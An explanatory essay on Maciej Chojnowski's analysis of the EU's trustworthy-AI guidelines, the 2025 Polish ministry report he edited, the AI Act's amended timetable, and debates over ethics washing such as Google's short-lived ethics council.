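# Maciej Chojnowski on trustworthy AI and turning ethics principles into practice

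## Who Maciej Chojnowski is and what the European guidelines say

Maciej Chojnowski writes and edits work on the ethics of technology in Poland. As of January 2025 he was programme director of the Centre for Technology Ethics (Centrum Etyki Technologii), a think tank he helped to found at the Humanites Institute in Warsaw. His recent work centres on "trustworthy AI", the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The term comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. In January 2025 the AI working group at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji) published *Jak używać sztucznej inteligencji zgodnie z wytycznymi Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie etyki?* ("How to use artificial intelligence in line with the European Commission's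 ethics guidelines"), a report on how organisations can follow the Guidelines. Chojnowski edited the report and wrote two of its nine chapters.

Chojnowski's background is in publishing and science communication. According to the career note in the 2025 report, he promoted high-performance computing at ICM, the University of Warsaw's supercomputing centre, and helped to create Otwarta Nauka ("Open Science"), a website that promotes open access to data and research. He also edited sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, where he handled ethics and law. According to the note, it was the first non-commercial portal on AI and digital technologies. His book *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji. Wprowadzenie* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction") came out in Warsaw in 2022 and was, according to the same note, the first popular synthesis in Polish on the responsible development of AI.

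In one of his interviews for the portal, Chojnowski talked with Przemysław Biecek, a professor at Warsaw University of Technology who builds tools for explaining the decisions of machine-learning models. Biecek said that people who build models knowingly accept some errors in exchange for speed, while users often expect no errors. Chojnowski suggested that explainable AI is part of a wider "responsible AI", which includes law, codes of conduct and public debate as well as ethics. Biecek agreed and compared AI to a hammer, saying that the ethical decisions belong to the people who make it or use it.

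In *Etyka technologii w programie kształcenia akademickiego doby AI*, a talk on university teaching, Chojnowski (2024) later placed the hammer comparison within a scheme of four ways of understanding technology, which he took from the philosopher Steven Umbrello. On the instrumental view, AI is a neutral tool, like a hammer or a knife. Determinists hold that technology drives social behaviour and that people have no influence over it. Constructivists regard technology as a product of social forces and study those forces instead of the tools. Chojnowski himself works from the interactionist view, on which technology is a social system or infrastructure. This view keeps parts of the instrumental and constructivist views, rejects determinism, and emphasises responsible design. On the instrumental view, ethical questions arise mainly when someone uses AI, whereas the interactionist view also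 calls for scrutiny of the earlier decisions made by designers, managers and regulators.

The Centre for Technology Ethics has a similar outlook. According to the University of Lodz's *Dr D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska w międzynarodowej radzie CET*, the centre's founders want a large group of stakeholders to take part in designing technologies, to prevent digital exclusion, discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. They also hope to influence legislation and spread methods for designing technology in line with values. The programme council has more than a dozen experts, including ethicists, economists, IT specialists and lawyers.

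Chojnowski also belongs to the ministry's AI working group (GRAI, from its Polish initials), where he leads a project on putting AI ethics requirements into practice. He sits on Technical Committee 338 of the Polish Committee for Standardization, the national partner of the international and European committees that write AI standards.

### The 2025 report and its authors

GRAI is an advisory group of outside experts. It once worked at the Chancellery of the Prime Minister. According to Moje Państwo's *GRAI*, its task there was to recommend conditions for developing AI in Polish companies and public bodies, propose projects that use AI, and run educational campaigns. An official reply to a parliamentary question, in the records of the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, lists AI, blockchain and quantum communication among the fields in which working groups support the Ministry of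 Digital Affairs. The experts work without pay, according to the government's website, gov.pl (2025), where the ministry announced the report on 31 January 2025.

Chojnowski chaired the work in GRAI's subgroup on ethics and law. In his foreword to the 2025 report he gives its purpose as recommendations for organisations that use AI, though the chapters also cover organisations that build it. Seven people wrote them:

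| Author | Subject of the chapter |
| --- | --- |
| Robert Sroka | The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a source of AI ethics |
| Alicja Kaszuba | How ethics, regulation and governance fit together in the digital sphere |
| Ewelina Bogiel | Ethics by principles and codes, and a critique of it |
| Iwona Karkliniewska | The ethical problems that organisations face with AI |
| Maciej Chojnowski | The concept of trustworthy AI: assumptions, aims and requirements |
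| Marzena Tyl | A review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice |
| Anna Kowalska | Ethics by Design, a method for teams that develop AI |
| Maciej Chojnowski | The structure of guidelines for organisations that use AI |
| Robert Sroka | Recommendations for central government |

Kowalska is named at the head of her chapter but not in the list of authors at the front. Bogiel, Kaszuba and Tyl are lawyers with compliance experience. Bogiel runs the compliance department of a financial institution, and Tyl is chief compliance officer at Poland's National Centre for Research and Development. Sroka is a partner in an investment fund and teaches business ethics. The group knows how companies and agencies adopt rules, which is probably why it gives attention to procedures, audits and the division of duties.

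Several chapters rest mainly on one outside source. Bogiel discusses a 2019 paper by Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, and Tyl discusses a 2021 study of ethics tools by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman. Chojnowski's two chapters explain the Guidelines and a document from an EU research project called SHERPA. In the foreword he defends this approach as intellectual honesty, and says that a reliable synthesis helps people find credible information in a complicated field. He advises readers to keep the original documents at hand, since the report should help people use them but cannot replace them. The report is best read as a guide to existing material, as it contains no new study of whether the methods it recommends work.

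The ministry's staff gave organisational support, but according to the disclaimer, GRAI's experts are solely responsible for the contents, and their opinions may not be treated as the official position of the Council of Ministers or any of its members.

Chojnowski also explains why the group chose not to focus on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. Several authors refer to it, but the group wanted to concentrate on the ethical side of trustworthy AI. The group also left out technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, because their text is protected by copyright and Chojnowski thought any discussion of it would have to stay superficial. A company that wants to know its legal duties or prepare for certification will therefore need other documents.

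### What the Guidelines contain

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG) in June 2018. According to a note at the front of the Slovak edition of its Guidelines, *Etické usmernenia pre dôveryhodnú umelú inteligenciu* (2021), the members support the overall framework but not necessarily every statement in the document. The note also mentions a pilot phase in which stakeholders were to test a list of points for assessing AI systems.

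The Guidelines run from the general to the particular, starting with three components of trustworthy AI. A system must be lawful, meaning it complies with applicable legislation. It must be ethical, which also covers questions the law does not settle. It must also be robust, which Chojnowski explains in the 2025 report as safe both in its technology and in how it fits its social surroundings. The Guidelines deal with ethics and robustness and leave lawfulness to legislation.

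Beneath the components lie fundamental rights, as the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights define them. The Charter dates from 2000 and has had binding force since 2009. The expert group picked out five families of rights as the most relevant: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. From these it derived four principles, which Chojnowski summarises along these lines:

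- Respect for human autonomy: people who interact with AI keep the ability to decide for themselves and to take part in democratic life, and they keep control over the system.
- Prevention of harm: AI does no damage to people, other living beings or the natural environment, and developers take special care where people are vulnerable or where one side holds much more power or information.
- Fairness: people share the benefits and costs of AI justly and without discrimination, and anyone whom a decision has wronged can challenge it and obtain redress.
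- Explicability: the purpose and abilities of a system are open, and the people whom its decisions affect can get an explanation of them. How full an explanation they need depends on the setting; health care calls for more than shopping recommendations do.

The expert group then developed the principles into seven requirements, each of which answers to at least one principle:

1. Human agency and oversight (from autonomy). Organisations assess the effect of a system on fundamental rights, give users the means to question its results, and keep a person in a position to supervise it.
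2. Technical robustness and safety (from prevention of harm). The system resists attacks, has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and gives accurate results that others can reproduce.
3. Privacy and data governance (from prevention of harm). Protection covers the data that users generate as well as the data that went in at the start, and written rules determine which staff may see personal data.
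4. Transparency (from explicability). Developers document the data and, as far as possible, the steps that led to a decision, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (from fairness). Teams remove bias as early as they can, preferably while they collect the data, and consult the people whom the system may affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being (from fairness and prevention of harm). Assessment takes in energy use, the supply chain, social relationships and the effect on democratic institutions.
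7. Accountability (from fairness, and a complement to the other six). Auditors can examine the system, people can report harm and claim redress, and work on the system stops if no ethically acceptable compromise between conflicting requirements exists.

Some of these items are already fairly specific. Human oversight, for example, comes in three forms. A "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A "human on the loop" can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors how it runs. A "human in command" oversees the system's operation as a whole and decides whether and when to use it. The guidelines leave open which form a given organisation should choose and who should do the supervising.

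### Why a project team cannot apply them directly

Chojnowski thinks the requirements, as the expert group published them, are too abstract to use effectively in design work. In his foreword he counts the Guidelines as an example of principlism, the approach that starts from a short list of general principles, usually set down in a code, and this weakness comes with the approach. In her chapter of the 2025 report, Bogiel gives autonomy, the avoidance of harm and justice as typical principles, and cites Mittelstadt's observation that such lists resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Doctors have professional councils, ethics committees and licensing to help them apply such principles in everyday practice, while AI developers are still testing ways to do so. Bogiel considers principlism an important step, but of little use on its own.

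Suppose a bank wants to use a model to assess loan applications and to meet the transparency requirement. The explanation an applicant receives should suit their level of knowledge, but the requirement leaves the bank's staff to decide who writes it, who checks that it matches what the model does, and when in the project they do this. Chojnowski also points out that making a system more transparent can make it less accurate, so a manager may also have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

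This missing work is called operationalisation, which means turning an abstract requirement into tasks that named people carry out at a given stage of a project. In his 2024 talk, Chojnowski paired it with "contextualisation", because the same requirement leads to different tasks in different settings. He assigned the work to project managers, programmers and suppliers, to the boards that introduce procedures, and to every employee who uses AI.

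Kowalska, who writes about Ethics by Design from a practitioner's standpoint, describes the same difficulty. She argues that people easily agree on values while these stay abstract, but that many projects lacked the tools to apply ethical requirements on a large scale. She names no projects and gives no figures, so this is one practitioner's testimony. It does fit with what the expert group conceded when it added a list of methods for meeting the requirements. The list includes technical methods, such as tools for explaining a model's decisions and benchmarks for its safety, and non-technical ones, such as standards and certification.

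Chojnowski adds that organisations have to reassess a system against the requirements after it goes into use, and should expect to change it as a result. Their tasks also depend on their role. A team that builds a model can choose the training data and the architecture, whereas a company or public office that buys a finished product mostly decides what to order, how to introduce it and how to monitor it. The report therefore covers two methods, Ethics by Design for organisations that develop AI and the SHERPA guidelines for those that use it.

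## What trustworthy AI means and where the guidelines are unclear

Most of Chojnowski's chapter on trustworthy AI, in the 2025 report by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, explains what the Guidelines contain. It also makes an argument about law: an organisation can comply with the whole of the AI Act and still have AI that does not deserve trust. Chojnowski does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

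1. Trustworthy AI rests on the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the Charter. People can enforce these rights in court. The rights also express the moral status of human beings, so they belong to ethics as well as to law.
2. Law separates what is permitted from what is forbidden.
3. Ethics also takes in questions that legislation does not cover yet, or will never cover. Chojnowski's examples are the direction in which technology should develop and conflicts between values.
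4. AI is trustworthy only if it is lawful, ethical and robust, all at once.
5. Compliance with the AI Act is therefore necessary, but it does not make a system trustworthy.

In his chapter of the same report, Robert Sroka connects the first step to the components. Fundamental rights fall under "lawful" because they are binding law, and under "ethical" because people hold them whatever the law says. For example, if a model marks down a loan applicant because she is a woman, she can go to court, but the bank would have wronged her even if no court would hear the case.

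In his 2024 talk, Chojnowski summarised the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that law determines what is allowed, while ethics suggests what to do so that people can live in a better world. He compared the ethics of technology to a moral compass. Alicja Kaszuba gives a fuller account in the 2025 report, based on a 2018 article by Floridi. In this account, digital regulation is enacted law, and digital ethics studies the moral problems that data and technology raise. Digital governance consists of the policies and strategies by which a society decides where technology should go, including the areas where it wants no technology. Ethics influences both regulation and governance. Kaszuba adds that regulation gives people too little guidance, or none, on which conduct is best.

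Law and ethics are less separate than this account suggests, because the AI Act itself requires some weighing of values. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the rule on live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. Police who want to use such a system must consider how serious the harm would be without it and how using it would affect people's rights. Chojnowski's third step still holds, since he only needs some questions to remain outside the law. For example, the AI Act gives little help to a company deciding which of two lawful products would be better for people.

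The conclusion follows from the definition in step 4, so it will not persuade anyone who uses "trustworthy" to mean "lawful and safe". The European Commission sometimes comes close to that usage. It writes on its *AI Act* web page that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

### Formal compliance

Chojnowski sees a serious risk that organisations will comply with the AI Act only formally and lose sight of the wider aim of AI that people can use without fear that it will systematically wrong them. The expert group similarly warned against treating its own Guidelines as a checklist to tick off mechanically, and wanted people to reason about each case in context. For example, a bank could tick off that it has told loan applicants about its model without considering whether the model suits them.

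Chojnowski gives no example of a company that complied on paper but missed the aim. He could hardly have done so in January 2025, because the first duties under the AI Act took effect that February. His warning is a prediction, but a plausible one given how compliance departments tend to work.

Chojnowski asks for AI systems to be reassessed after deployment. Kaszuba supplies a reason to do this, because once a system is in use, people can assess its effects with data that did not exist at the design stage. The AI Act includes a similar idea, called post-market monitoring, which has providers review how their systems have worked in use to see whether they need to correct anything. Repeating an assessment does not by itself prevent formalism, since a company can tick the same boxes every year. Chojnowski thinks the company has to repeat the ethical reasoning as well.

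### Nemitz's objection to trust

The term "trustworthy AI" has critics inside the EU institutions too. Paul Nemitz of the European Commission advised particular caution about the idea of trusting AI at a June 2022 conference, held by the Centre for Technology Ethics, on what AI ethics needs beyond a set of principles. He argued that people must keep a critical attitude towards all forms of power, including power exercised through technology. Chojnowski reports the objection in his chapter and himself describes the call for trust as rather idealistic. But he argues that readers should look at the context the term comes from, the components of the concept and the links between them, rather than dwell on the term itself or on whether the experts chose it well.

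If Nemitz objects only to the wording, the reply is adequate. The requirements allow for distrust by letting users question a result, auditors examine the system, and people wronged by a decision claim redress. A citizen who does these things is being critical in the way Nemitz wants. Moreover, "trustworthy" means that a system deserves trust, not that people already trust it.

But this reply doesn't fully answer Nemitz, whose objection was about power. The Guidelines allow internal as well as external audits, so the organisation that built or runs a system will often be the one judging whether it is trustworthy. The name matters because it is the part the public hears. A bank that calls its loan model trustworthy encourages applicants to be less wary of a decision over which the bank holds nearly all the power.

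The name is also hard to separate from the concept, because winning people's trust was an aim of the policy from the beginning. Chojnowski quotes, with approval, a Commission communication of 8 April 2019 that presents trusted, human-centric AI as a distinctive European brand.

Chojnowski's own views could have supported a better answer to Nemitz. In his 2024 talk, he listed surveillance, manipulation and the concentration of power by monopolists among the problems of AI, and noted that many questions in the ethics of technology are political because they concern institutions and whole communities. He could have replied that an organisation deserves the label only for as long as outsiders can check what it does and make it stop. He directs readers to the components of the concept but doesn't say this, so I think Nemitz's objection still stands in part.

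### Inconsistencies in the structure

Chojnowski tells readers to study how the parts of the concept of trustworthy AI fit together. In footnotes to his chapter in the 2025 report, he writes that they do not quite fit.

One unclear point concerns the AI Act's preamble, whose numbered "recitals" explain the purpose of the articles. The text of *Recital 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to "seven non-binding ethical principles", but the items it lists, such as technical robustness and human agency and oversight, are the Guidelines' seven requirements, not their four principles. Chojnowski thinks the wording could mislead people but should cause no real misunderstanding, because the recital names and describes all seven items. He is probably right, but someone who knows the Guidelines only through this recital will not learn that the four principles exist, and will have nothing more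 basic to turn to when two requirements conflict.

Another problem is that the guidelines leave the law out of their method for achieving trustworthy AI, although trustworthy AI must also be lawful. The expert group calls the four principles "ethical principles" but also the foundations of trustworthy AI as a whole. It then derives the seven requirements from them and presents these as the way to achieve trustworthy AI. A team could work through all seven, conclude that it had finished, and still have a system that breaks the law.

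Chojnowski mentions the obvious defence that the Guidelines do not deal with legal matters, but he prefers to read the principles as covering the whole concept of trustworthy AI. He thinks the AI Act's preamble supports him because it cites the requirements. Recital 27 is weak support, since it describes them as non-binding and separates them from the Act's legal requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 7* is stronger support because it states that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the Guidelines into account. The legislators therefore at least meant the experts' work to inform binding law.

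Robustness has a similar problem. At the top level it is one of three components, alongside ethics. Further down it appears only as "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements derived from ethical principles, which makes it part of ethics. Chojnowski accepts that safety is too large a subject for the Guidelines to cover fully, but he says that mixing the levels makes the document's logic harder to follow and exposes it to a charge of redundancy.

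The guidelines' practical requirements leave out law and misplace robustness because the expert group named three components of trustworthy AI but derived all the requirements from the ethical one. Many project teams will never notice, but this could matter when an organisation divides up the work. A security department and an ethics committee may each assume that the other is responsible for robustness, and both may assume that the lawyers have been involved from the start.

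### The example of crime prediction

The expert group accepts that its principles can conflict, and gives the use of AI to predict crime as an example. Such a system may serve the principle of prevention of harm by stopping crimes before they happen, but it depends on surveillance, which conflicts with respect for human autonomy and also intrudes on privacy. Chojnowski writes that people should resolve a conflict like this through ethical reasoning, not arbitrarily, but he does not say what the solution would be.

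Suppose a police force is choosing between two systems. One uses records of past burglaries to forecast which streets burglars will target. The other gives every resident a risk score based on their movements, purchases and contacts. Both are meant to prevent harm, but scoring residents requires the police to watch many people who have done nothing wrong. If the street forecasts prevent almost as many burglaries, the extra surveillance is out of proportion to its purpose. The Guidelines' principle of fairness includes proportionality, so the police should reject the scores.

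The choice is harder if the scores would prevent far more burglaries. Under the accountability requirement, an organisation may then look for a compromise that does not violate fundamental rights. Chojnowski names human dignity as one thing that is not open to compromise. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the organisation must stop developing or using the system in the form that raises the objection. This wording leaves room for a redesign, so the police could abandon the scores and keep the street forecasts.

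Chojnowski's summary does not specify who applies the rule. This is a problem because a police force that has already paid for a system has an obvious interest in finding the compromise acceptable.

The law has since settled part of the question. The European Commission lists individual crime prediction among the nine practices prohibited under the AI Act. The ban took effect in February 2025 and, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers only systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

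If the residents' scores are based on profiling alone, they are illegal, and the police have no trade-off to consider. This ban does not apply to the street forecasts, which do not assess individuals, and it might not apply to a score that combined profiling with other evidence. Those designs still need the kind of reasoning the expert group had in mind in 2019. The example fits Chojnowski's point that ethics covers questions that legislation does not yet address, and it shows that legislation may address only some of them.

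Crime prediction also led Chojnowski to question whether the Guidelines' principles only forbid abuses or also call for beneficial uses of AI. The expert group's descriptions mostly suggest that they only forbid abuses. But if the principle of preventing harm can justify a crime prediction system, it is also a reason to build some AI systems. Chojnowski concludes that the Guidelines leave this ambiguity unresolved.

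I think this is the most important of his criticisms, because the answer changes what an organisation has to do. A hospital that decides against a useful diagnostic system has done nothing wrong if the principles only forbid harmful uses, but if they also call for beneficial ones, it has to answer for the patients the system would have helped. The broader reading has a drawback too, since the maker of almost any intrusive system can point to some harm it prevents.

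Chojnowski's own chapter contains some evidence for the broader reading. In his summary, respect for autonomy includes requiring AI to support people. He ends by noting that the Commission wanted trustworthy AI to remove dangers and also to drive innovation that is good for people and the environment. The expert group developed that second aim separately, in its policy and investment recommendations of June 2019. The ambiguity remains, however, because an aim of EU policy is not yet a duty for a particular hospital or police force.

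### The AI Act in December 2026

Chojnowski writes in the 2025 report that many of the Guidelines' requirements coincide with those of the AI Act, and that the two texts are complementary. Since then the EU has changed the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed some of the most important duties. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

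| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
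| 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety law already covers |

Everything down to the entry for 2 December 2026 is now in force. The rules still to come are the high-risk ones, which cover uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

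In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council explain that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards, national authorities and procedures for checking systems were all late. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026. The legislators had run into the difficulty that Chojnowski sees in the Guidelines, since general requirements still have to be operationalised even when they are legally binding.

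The amendments also softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new prohibition, however, tightened the rules. Legislators added it in response to the spread of "nudification" apps after the original Act.

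In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only gained time. Unlike Chojnowski, she starts from the complaint that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right that the substance has hardly changed, most of the overlap Chojnowski saw between the two texts will remain when the high-risk rules apply.

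Until then, the texts complement each other less well in practice than in theory. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications is already bound by data protection law, but because credit scoring is a high-risk use, the relevant rules of the AI Act will not apply to it until December 2027. The Guidelines call for human oversight, explanations and a way to challenge the result, but no authority can fine the bank for ignoring them. If the bank follows them now, it will be doing voluntarily much of what the law will later require, but if it doesn't, it can still truthfully say that it complies with the AI Act as it stands. The postponement therefore strengthens Chojnowski's argument that compliance is not enough, but it also leaves loan applicants with less protection than he had reason to expect in January 2025.

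## Ethics washing and the responsibility of organisations

Ethics washing means using ethical codes, boards or language to improve an organisation's image without changing what it does. It is the ethical counterpart of "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. A bank that complies with the AI Act and claims nothing more misleads nobody, but critics may accuse it of ethics washing if it also advertises an ethics board and goes on scoring loan applicants exactly as before.

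Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed academic definitions of ethics washing and found that they differ on whether intentions matter. They chose a definition based on behaviour alone, under which an organisation engages in ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act in ways that sufficiently match the signal. They did so because outsiders can observe what a company does but can only guess at its motives. They leave open how close the match has to be.

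On this definition, an organisation can be guilty of ethics washing even if the people doing its ethics work are sincere. Suppose the members of a bank's ethics board want fairer lending, but the team that builds the loan model ignores them. The bank is ethics washing if it advertises the board, whereas its ethics are merely ineffective if it never mentions the board in public. Box-ticking is a separate fault, because a compliance department can fill in a checklist without thinking about the applicants and still make no ethical claim to anyone. It becomes ethics washing when the bank presents the completed checklist as proof that its lending is fair.

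The remedy still depends on whether the board was set up sincerely. A sincere but powerless board needs more power, but a company that set up its board for publicity is unlikely to grant it any.

### The portal's warning and Google's council

The portal sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, where Chojnowski edited ethics and law, published an article called *Czy grozi nam odwrót od etyki SI?* ("Are we facing a retreat from AI ethics?"). His role as editor is not enough to attribute its argument to him, because the portal had other writers, such as Anna Zagórna, whose 2020 report on the European Commission's AI plans Wieczorek cites.

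*Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish study of AI ethics codes, quotes the article's main claim that society cannot leave reflection on AI ethics to technology companies alone, because if people equate AI ethics with corporate self-regulation, they will stop trusting it as a field of research. According to the article, this loss of trust had already begun. Companies wrote their own codes and appointed councils of ethics specialists, and some paid for research. Commentators doubted that company-funded research centres could stay neutral, and people gradually came to associate ethical AI with image-building and lobbying.

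The article therefore focuses more on the damage to ethics itself than on deceived customers. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) describes a similar retreat among academics. Some want to replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against turning criticism of ethics washing into criticism of ethics as such. *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (Parviainen) goes further than the portal on funding, describing a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies buy ethics and university laboratories supply it. Company funding gives readers a reason to check a study for bias, though it does not prove that the study is biased.

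The portal also covered the failure of Google's ethics council, which has become a standard example of ethics washing. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to advise on difficult questions such as face recognition, and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* described Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, as a controversial member. The Star's *Google AI ethics council is falling apart after a week* (2019) described the council as a way to appease critics while Google pursued lucrative cloud-computing deals.

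Bryson (2019), a member of the council, gives a more favourable account in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*. She writes that at its first meeting the council would have spent a whole day testing a face recognition policy that Google staff had drafted. That was at least a quarter of the time the company expected from members.

Biddle and colleagues attribute the council's weakness to its structure rather than its members. The council sat outside the company, its unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's development teams could ignore its advice. Using a theory of organisations from 1971, they contrast this with an ethics office that has power because it helps the company cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and does work so central that closing it would cause serious disruption. Google's council clearly failed the last condition, because Google dissolved it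 before any team had needed to wait for its advice.

The episode is weaker evidence of ethics washing than people generally think. The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened to it. But the council's design would have let Google advertise it and ignore all its recommendations.

### Metzinger's charge against the Guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, made the same accusation against the Guidelines themselves. In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he called the document deliberately vague and described trustworthy AI as a marketing story invented by industry. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, industry representatives resisted, and the final text only called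 such uses "critical concerns". Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean that industry prolongs ethical debate to delay binding law.

Others have had the same suspicion about ethics documents in general. In *The False Promise of "Ethical AI"*, published by Project Syndicate in 2020, Maciej Kuziemski called policymakers' enthusiasm for ethical AI a euphemism for inaction that benefits the industry.

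The expert group can answer the charge that it wanted ethics in place of law by pointing to the Guidelines, which make lawfulness one of the three components of trustworthy AI. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the charge of vagueness.

Metzinger's criticism of vagueness has some support. Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared the Guidelines with documents from Google, the British government and the engineering association IEEE. They concluded that such texts need a measurable component, because demanding "robust" AI without metrics is like telling a person to be good. However, they mistake "lawful, ethical and robust" for the EU's principles and record fairness as missing, although it is one of the Guidelines' four principles.

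Later events count against the charge of delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the Guidelines came out, and the Act bans social scoring, which was on Metzinger's list. In the 2025 report by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, Robert Sroka argues that the Act would not exist without the Guidelines' detailed interpretation of fundamental rights. His only evidence is the resemblance between the texts. The Commission might have legislated anyway, but any industry plan to use the ethics debate to prevent regulation failed.

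Metzinger's complaint that the group diluted its red lines is better supported. The AI Act does not apply to military systems, so it still lacks the ban on autonomous weapons that he wanted. Yet he also conceded in 2019 that the Guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world, so they are better described as a weak compromise than as ethics washing.

### What doctors have and AI developers lack

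Vagueness does less harm in a profession that has other ways of guiding its members. In the 2025 report, Ewelina Bogiel uses Brent Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine to explain why principles alone do not work for AI. New law has affected some of the comparison's four parts more than others.

The first is a common aim. Doctors work for the patient's health and have a moral duty to defend the patient's interests, even against those of the institution. The developers and users of an AI system may want different things, and nobody is clearly in the patient's position. A company that builds a loan model works for the bank, and the loan applicant is not a party to their contract. The AI Act gives such people some protection, but it doesn't require developers to put them first.

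Medicine also has a long professional history, with norms that run from the Hippocratic oath to the declarations of Geneva and Helsinki, and licensing that keeps unqualified people out. AI developers come from many disciplines with different cultures and incentives, and have no agreed view of what it means ethically to do their job well. The law has hardly changed this, since the AI Act does not require a licence to build a model.

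AI also lacks medicine's proven methods of putting principles into practice. Bogiel adds that companies often develop AI behind closed doors, and that consulting the people affected and bringing in ethicists takes time and money. The AI Act has started to help by specifying what developers of high-risk systems must test and document, but the EU has postponed those rules.

The last part is accountability, where new law has made the most difference. A doctor who breaks the law or the profession's code faces sanctions, whereas Bogiel writes that AI lacks mechanisms of legal and professional accountability. Most of the AI Act's penalties now apply, and the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, the Commission has dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which Alicja Kaszuba still lists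 in the 2025 report. The AI Act's fines also fall mainly on organisations. Unlike a doctor, a programmer who knowingly builds an unfair loan model does not risk losing the right to practise.

Bogiel warns that, at worst, principles without such support serve to manipulate an organisation's image. Kaszuba, who is more relaxed about image, describes ethical codes partly as declarations to customers and expects these to help companies sell their products. In his foreword, Chojnowski also hopes that trustworthy products will give European firms a competitive advantage. Advertising good conduct is fine, but a company that uses its code as advertising has a reason to publish it whether or not anyone follows it.

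### Four dimensions of AI governance

In his October 2024 lecture on university teaching, Chojnowski set out what organisations and governments should do besides writing ethics codes. He starts from the interactionist view of technology, which holds that responsibility lies not only with users but also with designers and the organisations that decide what to build or buy. Determinism would excuse them all, since people could hardly be responsible for technology they had no influence over.

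Sroka makes a similar point in the 2025 report. He says that "AI ethics" really means the ethics of people towards AI, and that when things go wrong, regulators, developers, scientists and users have failed, and they give excuses such as competitiveness or the laws of capitalism. Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can itself help people hide their own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody.

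To divide up this responsibility, Chojnowski uses a scheme from the Centre for Technology Ethics. It concerns AI governance, meaning all the people, institutions, processes and tools through which AI is managed, from international bodies down to individuals. The scheme has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it involves | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutionalisation | Setting norms through legislation, such as the AI Act, or self-regulation, such as a company's code | Government, regulators, supervisory bodies, industry associations, boards and managers |
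| Operationalisation and contextualisation | Carrying out the requirements in each project, with methods such as Ethics by Design or technical standards | Project managers, programmers, suppliers, boards and all employees who use AI |
| Integration | Connecting work on trustworthy AI with other programmes, such as cybersecurity or the well-being of people and nature | Governments, regulators, industry organisations, boards and managers |
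| Internalisation | Moving from a purely formal concern with procedures to real acceptance of the declared values | The whole organisation, especially its leaders |

Company codes are only one part of one dimension of this scheme. An organisation's leaders have a role in all four dimensions, so a bank's board cannot fulfil its duty by approving a code and leaving the rest to programmers. However, the scheme assigns tasks to groups. If "the whole organisation" is responsible for internalisation, each department can assume that another is dealing with it, so the bank still has to make particular people responsible.

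Internalisation separates real ethics from ethics washing, but it is the hardest dimension to observe. Nobody outside a bank can see whether its managers believe in the values on its website. Chojnowski suggests no way of checking in his slides, but following the behavioural approach of Biddle and colleagues, one could look for decisions in which the organisation gave something up. A bank could publish how many models it withdrew or changed after an ethical review. Outsiders could ask whether the ethics staff can delay a launch, and what happened to employees who objected to one.

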